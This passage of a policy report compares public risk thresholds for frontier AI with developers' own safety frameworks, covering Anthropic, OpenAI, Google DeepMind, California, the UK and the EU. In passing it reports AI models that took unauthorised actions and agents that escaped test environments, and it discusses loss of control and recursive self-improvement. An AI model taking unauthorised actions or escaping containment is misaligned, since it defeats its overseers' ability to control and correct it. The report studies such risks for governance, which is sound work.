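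| California's recommendations, Governor of California | The state | Independent tests during training, development and deployment | The state, in an emergency |
| Hazard scale, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Full access for federal examiners inside the company | Nobody expressly |
| Microsoft | Governments | Government tests before release, for the most advanced models | Governments, through powers that legislation grants in advance |
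| Senate draft, Stan | Congress, through a duty of care | Proof of reasonable precautions, on request | The federal government |

The British committee comes closest to the precautionary requirement this report describes. It identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements and recommends ways to close each one. The first gap is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Later ones include the absence of proof of safety before release and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. However, a select committee can only make recommendations, and Britain had no legislation on frontier AI safety for it to build on.

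The unsigned American framework would give NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to agree on and publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check it against real incidents. It is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Under the biosafety levels, a laboratory needs sealed suits and airlocks to work with Ebola, but little more than a sink and lab coats to work with harmless bacteria.

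Such a scale is a set of capability thresholds. The agencies would decide which safeguards go with which level of danger, but nobody would necessarily decide how much risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place. The agencies could set the levels by working back from a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. If they did not, the scale would have much the same structure as a company's safety framework, but the agencies would write it instead of the company. That would still matter a great deal to people who object mainly to companies judging themselves.

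California's recommendations would also have the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for every AI company. Xavier Becerra, who takes over from Newsom as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. He said the companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, complained that a frontier developer's staff cafeteria receives more oversight than its models.

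The demand has support well beyond specialists in AI safety. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organisations as different as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, and to let states add stricter ones. Three weeks later Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published six principles that include mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

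Microsoft's support is more surprising, since its own products might have to pass the tests. It thinks governments should set standards for safety and robustness, and that some capabilities may become too consequential for private companies to control alone. It also wants governments to build on existing industry practices and involve industry experts from the start, which a sceptic could see as a way for large companies to write the rules for smaller rivals. But Microsoft says governments should keep authority over the requirements and over consequential decisions, and it would limit mandatory government tests to models at the "true frontier", which few small companies build.

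### What developers would have to prove

These proposals often include only one of the two elements, public standards and proof by the developer. For the Senate draft, senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The developer would have to supply the proof, as under affirmative safety, but only when asked, and it would have to show reasonable care rather than a risk below a set threshold. A company could meet that duty of care by taking every precaution that is reasonable by its industry's standards, and still fail a risk threshold because it left a 1-in-100 chance of a mass-casualty attack that the industry did not yet know how to reduce.

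Under the November recommendations, California would require independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment. Existing law already provides some of what this would need. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), with which Newsom began the review in September, notes that he had just signed legislation to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks, and to regulate AI auditors. Senate Bill 53, another Californian law on frontier AI, took effect earlier in 2026 and lets developers set the threshold. The recommendations would make outside review mandatory for developers and give reviewers a state standard to test against.

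The hazard scale would rely heavily on federal examiners working inside the companies, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk while the company was still building it. The Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories for this purpose. Examiners could see the evidence themselves without depending on the company for it, but this arrangement shifts some of the burden of proof back to the state. The proposal does not specify that a company must wait if examiners cannot tell whether its model is dangerous. Its rules for military AI are closer to affirmative safety, since contractors would have to document their risk assessments and pass independent tests before deployment, and could face penalties for hiding serious risks.

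Microsoft proposes combining a company's internal evaluations with assessments by qualified outsiders and, for the most consequential risks, tests by government. It argues that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. This argument is most plausible for biological and nuclear weapons, where a good test may require secrets that no government would share with a company. The results would "inform decisions" about what may proceed and under which safeguards. That wording leaves open whether a model that performs badly must stay off the market.

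The British committee wants evidence of safety before release and independent verification of developers' claims. It also lists controls on training, containment and internal deployment (a company's use of a model in its own work) among the gaps. The September incidents and earlier ones involved models under test, so a rule that applied only once a product went on sale would not have covered them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee points out that this does not guarantee access to a new model before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

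### Who could stop a release

A veto over releases and an emergency shutdown power put the burden of proof on different parties. With a veto, the model stays off the market until the developer satisfies the authority. With a shutdown power, the model is already in use, and officials have to decide that something has gone wrong badly enough to justify switching it off. They would have to do this quickly, against the wishes of the company and perhaps of many millions of customers.

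California's proposed shutdown power would apply in emergencies when companies refuse to act against systems that have gone wrong, according to Johnson (2026), *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would also need verified procedures for containing their own models. A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such powers seem worth having, but they are useless once a developer has published a model's weights. For this reason, the British committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap.

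The Californian report is more precautionary about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state would have the power to cap it before anybody had shown that a particular project was dangerous. Microsoft would also limit autonomous AI research, and would tighten the limits as the systems became more capable and less supervised. For other dangerous capabilities, the company wants legislatures to authorise increasingly strict measures ahead of time, so that governments don't have to pass a law in the middle of a crisis. A government could first demand more information or tests, then attach conditions to deployment and, in the worst case, restrict a developer's access to computing power.

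The Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, which is the strongest federal power in any of these American proposals. It would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, California could lose its stricter rules in exchange for a duty of care, a trade the organisations behind the September letter had asked senators to avoid.

In October 2026 the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The amendment was not yet law. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the day should mark the start of "a new conversation about AI". Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the exchange and wrote that Burnham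 had taken up many of the committee's principles (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Endorsing principles in evidence to MPs still falls well short of giving the government power to stop a release.

### Prohibition until safety is shown

Some people want to prohibit the development and release of the most powerful AI systems until someone has shown that they are safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argues that developers should have to prove that the probability of losing control of their systems is very low. He compares AI with nuclear power, where operators must satisfy regulators that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. He thinks the limit for AI should be much stricter, because a meltdown does not threaten all of humanity.

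The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, applies the same default to AI that would far outperform people at essentially every mental task. Its signatories, who include Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Russell described this as a demand for adequate safety measures, rather than a ban in the usual sense, from an industry whose own leaders speak of a significant chance of human extinction. The statement has no legal force, gives no figure for an acceptable risk and names no body to decide when scientists agree, so a legislature would have to set the figure and choose the body.

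In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as the magazine *Reason* reported in November in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress.

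Supporters of the strict form generally think that no developer could pass at present. One reason is that a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a million trials. Nobody can run that experiment on the loss of control over a superintelligence, because one failure might be irreversible. The trials would also have to resemble real use so closely that the model could not tell the difference. Aircraft engineers avoid needing so many trials by calculating the reliability of the whole from parts they understand, but researchers do not yet understand the parts of a large language model well enough to do the same.

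The incidents of 2026 strengthened this view. If companies could not keep their current agents inside a test environment, it is hard to see how they could prove control over much more capable ones. Recursive self-improvement makes proof harder still, because a safety case for one model may provide little evidence that a successor designed by that model is safe. In the letter that Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute reported evidence that AI was already speeding up the development of new models, and said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

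Critics mainly reply that a standard nobody can meet is a ban, and that calling it a safety requirement hides what people would lose, including any medicines and discoveries the forbidden systems could have produced. In the earlier arithmetic, the case for waiting weakened as the delay grew, and this delay might never end. Developers in countries without the rule might build the forbidden systems anyway, perhaps with less care. Critics add that a broad definition of "precursor" traits could catch products that people already use, which is the objection in *Reason*'s title.

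Russell's side can answer that regulators do not lower the standard for a reactor because its designer cannot work out how to make it safe. If the harm is human extinction, the loss to weigh against delay is also far larger than $300 billion, so even a long delay could be justified. This answer is persuasive for superintelligence, provided that the chance of losing control is not already negligible and that a ban would stop other countries from building it. It is much less persuasive for the models on sale in 2026, whose dangers are more limited and whose benefits people would lose at once. The Act's list of precursors matters so much because it determines which of these two cases a model falls under.

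## The case for thresholds written by developers in their safety frameworks

Until a legislature adopts one of those public standards, developers' own thresholds govern most releases in practice. Defenders of this arrangement mostly argue that a company can write a threshold, test a model against it and correct its own mistakes now, while legislators are still deciding what to require. Few of them want companies to have final authority permanently.

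### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted dangers into "AI Safety Levels" and listed the controls each level needed. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The UK government was then encouraging frontier developers to publish their safety policies before a summit that November. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

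Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies could base the thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the state of the safeguards or some mixture. A company could therefore comply by listing dangerous capabilities, without stating what probability of catastrophe it would tolerate. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit and secured the commitments, let each company decide which risks were intolerable.

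### How three developers' frameworks work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all pair dangerous capabilities with safeguards. None gives a figure for the risk that may remain once the safeguards are in place.

| Developer | Dangers with thresholds | Who decides | Test for the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
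| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company explains whether the benefits justify it |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | "Sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades human control | Internal governance bodies | An acceptable level, without a number |

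Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). One of its thresholds covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and cause catastrophic damage with them. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain a package of safeguards called ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. The package includes classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also rewards outsiders who find ways around the filters, gathers intelligence on attackers and guards the model's weights against theft.

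A higher threshold applies once a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic would then extend the ASL-3 package to more kinds of use. It recommends considerably more for the industry as a whole, namely that every frontier developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing it. This is close to the safety case that Wasil and colleagues ask for, except that they would replace "significantly" with a number. But Anthropic writes of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

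Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Most of the time, neither situation is likely to hold, because the leading developers are close in capability and differ in how careful they are. When neither holds, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but has not promised one.

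Anthropic promises in every case to produce a Risk Report every three to six months on the models it has released and some that it uses internally. The report must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether to proceed. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must also approve the report. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. They may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

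OpenAI defines two levels of capability for each danger. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. The company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A full risk threshold would also limit how likely that harm may be, which OpenAI does not do.

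The framework had a serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI evaluated Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. This resembles strong precaution, applied by a developer to its own threshold. But OpenAI would also be the one to judge whether its safeguards against that danger were good enough.

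In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the one for weapons of mass destruction if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale. This wording is closer to a risk threshold than that of the company's rivals because it refers to expected harm, although the framework doesn't specify how much expected harm is too much. Staff run early-warning tests that should alert them before a model reaches the level. The company then strengthens its security and writes a safety case for the release, and a governance body inside Google has to find the case adequate.

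### Why developers might write better thresholds than legislators

Developers know their models better than anyone else does, which is a good reason to let them write capability thresholds, if not to let them set the acceptable level of risk. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much technical judgement this can take. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so "effective" computing power grows by a factor of

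3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic's first wording of the threshold, in February 2026, did not make clear whether it meant twice as much progress or twice as much output per researcher. The company clarified this in April. In July it also decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. A legislator without access to the company's research would have struggled even to notice the problem that the July change addressed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold.

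Defenders of frameworks also point out that capabilities are easier to test than risks. This is probably their best technical argument, but it has weakened as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, much like the one it would have had to write if the model had crossed the threshold. That was a sensible response to an unclear test, and the company didn't need anyone's permission to make it.

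In 2023 the UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. Anthropic now doubts that it can describe the decisive tests in advance, so its policy calls for strong arguments instead. The company concedes that two developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment looks like. A capability threshold that depends on someone's judgment of an argument has some of the same difficulty as a risk threshold, but it still requires fewer guesses because nobody has to estimate how many terrorists will attempt an attack.

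A company can correct its policy quickly. Anthropic rewrote its framework on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July. Some of the earlier changes came from experience that nobody had in 2023. For example, the original policy required comprehensive tests every three months, and the company found that its staff were rushing to finish them when they could have been improving their methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. If a statute had set the three-month interval, the rushed tests might have continued for years.

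The drawback of speed is that a company can loosen its thresholds as quickly as it tightens them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. The argument from flexibility therefore applies most to testing methods, which go out of date, and least to the level of danger at which a developer has to stop, which does not need to change every few weeks.

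### Whether good practice spreads

Supporters also hope that a developer's framework will influence governments and other companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

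Two of Anthropic's main rivals published frameworks within eight months of its first, which fits this account. But the British government was also asking for such policies during that period, and the Seoul summit gave companies another reason to have one, so it is hard to tell how much was due to competition for staff.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting effect but calls the "top" that Anthropic has reached "woefully inadequate". He also argues that a company that races to the front to set an example pulls its rivals into a faster race. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He believes that a leading company can pull others upwards more strongly but also speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz sees this last point as a reason not to race for the lead.

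Frameworks can also give legislators a starting point. If politicians become serious about AI risk, they can make existing company practice the legal minimum, and if they don't, the voluntary practice is better than nothing. There are signs that legislators have begun to do this. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its safety practices correspond to new Californian and European rules, which build on developers' frameworks. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including some internal practices that go further than the law requires.

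### The problem of less careful rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped this unconditional commitment because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might be less safe as a result. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

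Google DeepMind stresses that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The argument has some merit, but every developer can make it by pointing to the others. The promise to stop in the Seoul commitments did not depend on what rivals were doing, and a threshold that can be relaxed whenever competitors are close offers the least protection when competition is most intense.

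The argument also supports a common rule better than it supports company thresholds, as the companies partly accept. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI argued similarly in June 2026 that democratic governments and "not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two of the three developers therefore defend their frameworks as interim measures until governments take over, and perhaps as a model for what governments should require.

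### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", so it would delay some launches until the classifiers improved. If frameworks can lead a developer to give up revenue for public safety, cases like this should show it.

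Amodei announced several other measures at the same time, and much of the press coverage conflated them. Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had also postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) mistakenly gives six weeks as the length of the release pause, which has no fixed end and lasts until the classifiers are good enough. That condition makes the release pause closer to a threshold than the training delay is. The pause applies only to general release, so selected partners may still get access. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had been releasing models to such partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic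 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei presenting the delay as a way for the company "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

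Anthropic's framework almost certainly did not require the release pause. By November the company had announced that it met the threshold for automated research, so its two commitments about highly capable models could in principle have applied. But the first applies only if there is clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". The second applies only if there is strong evidence that every such rival can show it has contained catastrophic risk, which is implausible after the summer's hacking incidents involving models from several companies.

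The policy does oblige Anthropic to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, so releasing a model with weaker ones would have broken that promise. But Amodei's complaint was that more capable models needed better classifiers. He also describes the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral". So the pause was management's choice, which the policy allows. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

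Defenders of developer-set thresholds can take some encouragement from this. Less than two weeks after going public, Anthropic held back products and moved more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work, without an order from any regulator. It had reached a technical judgement about its own filters that an outside body might have taken months to reach. It had also taken similar steps in the summer, after Claude models took unauthorised actions, when it paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous job.

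The pause is much weaker evidence for the written framework. Managers stopped the release by applying a standard of their own, not the published thresholds or the rules about delay, and the same managers will decide when the classifiers have met that standard. Under the same policy, a more impatient chief executive could probably have gone ahead, provided the classifiers were as robust as the original ones. A precautionary requirement might have produced the same pause, and it would also have given somebody outside the company the right to insist on it.

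It is also unclear how much the restraint cost. Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have believed that a careful company would do better in the long run, or they may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's share price isn't enough to tell which. The announcement also came while the company was under pressure from former allies. Just before its stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

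### The law that Amodei proposes

Amodei does not want safety to depend on choices like this one. He had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The November essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

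Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has already let some in, including METR, which tests the abilities of advanced models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

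The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more powerful model, a developer would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei thinks a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days might be right if every developer has to observe it. His company, Anthropic, is so far trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which it may extend. The difference roughly indicates how much competition shortens the wait a company will accept by itself.

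Amodei suggests two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. A law could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, or it could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it would give a company that wanted to move faster a reason to build safer technology. Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was warranted.

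This second method would keep the structure of a safety framework but take the decision away from the company. It would also be precautionary, because a model past the threshold would stay blocked until its safeguards improved to match. Like the hazard scale in the unsigned American framework, it would not by itself settle how much risk is acceptable, and the phrase "corresponding improvements" is no more precise than "sufficiently minimized".

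Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of developers' existing liability. A company that failed to take reasonable care would still be liable for the harm it caused, even if it had complied with every AI rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and both think liability is not enough without regulation.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree more about how far careful work can reduce the danger. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and he believes developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but objects that Amodei asserts more than he argues that developers can make the risks very small.

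## Laws that require a safety framework and leave the threshold to the developer

Amodei's federal law is still a proposal, but the European Union and three American states have turned parts of the voluntary system into law. These laws require large developers to write a safety framework, follow it and be honest about it, but let them decide how much risk is acceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around published frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

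### Why legislators left the number out

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, he agreed with its goals but opposed "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis". He then convened a group of experts, who proposed a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which follows their advice. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

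The case for this approach is mostly that legislators lack evidence about which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies, which have much of the expertise, disclose evidence that later laws can use.

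A legislator who wanted to cap the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at 1 in 10,000 would need to know roughly how much current models help an attacker and how often their safeguards fail. AI companies hold most of that information. If every large developer had to publish its risk assessments and report its accidents, the legislator could see after a few years whose predictions had held up, and could then set a number with less guesswork.

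In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Mandatory transparency also lets the state hold developers to their safety commitments without writing those commitments itself.

Better data could show how likely an attack is, but not how much risk of one the public should accept. Limited knowledge is therefore a good reason to let developers choose tests and safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them set the acceptable level of risk. Defenders of these laws can fairly reply that a public limit would do little until somebody could test a model against it.

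### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for what it calls high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or helping to run a medical device. The second category includes frontier models.

On the first track, Article 9 requires providers to manage a system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider has to identify the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgement, but in practice the provider does, because it has the duty to manage the risks. For most sensitive uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance before sale. Outside bodies check some systems, including many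 medical devices, and national authorities can challenge a provider's judgement later.

Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. For example, a company that sells software for reading X-rays might decide that the software may miss no more than 2% of tumours, then test it on several thousand scans with known results. This limit resembles a precautionary threshold, except that the company sets it. It is also much easier to test than a limit on terrorist attacks, because missed tumours are common enough to count.

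The Act originally set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to apply the duty from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. On that timetable, no provider has to comply with Article 9 yet.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

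The EU already uses this approach. Its AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can meet that duty. Each signatory commits to a procedure for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta declined. A company that declines must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

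A provider that signs the Code first identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers", which are essentially capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The provider may also include risk estimates in its tiers, but the Code doesn't require this.

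The provider then specifies the safeguards each tier requires and justifies its claim that using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. A provider can therefore complete the procedure without giving a figure for the probability of a catastrophe.

The Code then requires a safety margin but leaves its size to the provider. The margin must allow for tests that understate what a model can do, later gains in capability, and the chance that people will get round the safeguards. For example, a provider might set its second biology tier at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and know that its earlier models scored up to 8 points higher once outsiders had learned how to prompt them. It would then be sensible for the provider to treat any new model that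 scores above 52% as having reached the tier.

Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If they haven't, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, this part of the Code makes no exception for companies with careless rivals, though a provider could presumably try to write one into its own criteria.

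This default is precautionary because a provider with inconclusive evidence has not determined that the risk is acceptable and so should not go ahead. But the provider makes that determination itself. The Code explicitly cites the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but concludes only that providers should consider trends in adoption and research when they look for risks.

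Before releasing a model, the provider must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the provider decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The report resembles the safety case of a precautionary regime, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve it before the model goes on sale. The Commission has, however, had powers to intervene since August 2026.

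CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it critical that providers define their tiers in advance. Providers choose how much risk to accept, but cannot adjust that choice to suit a particular release. This protection seems real but limited, because a provider may update its framework as long as it records what changed and why, and gives the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. A company could therefore loosen a tier for its next model if it was willing to defend the change to a regulator.

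### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires less than the Code. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and its main duties apply to "large" developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The statute (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, 2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company, but the statute doesn't specify how low the risk must be.

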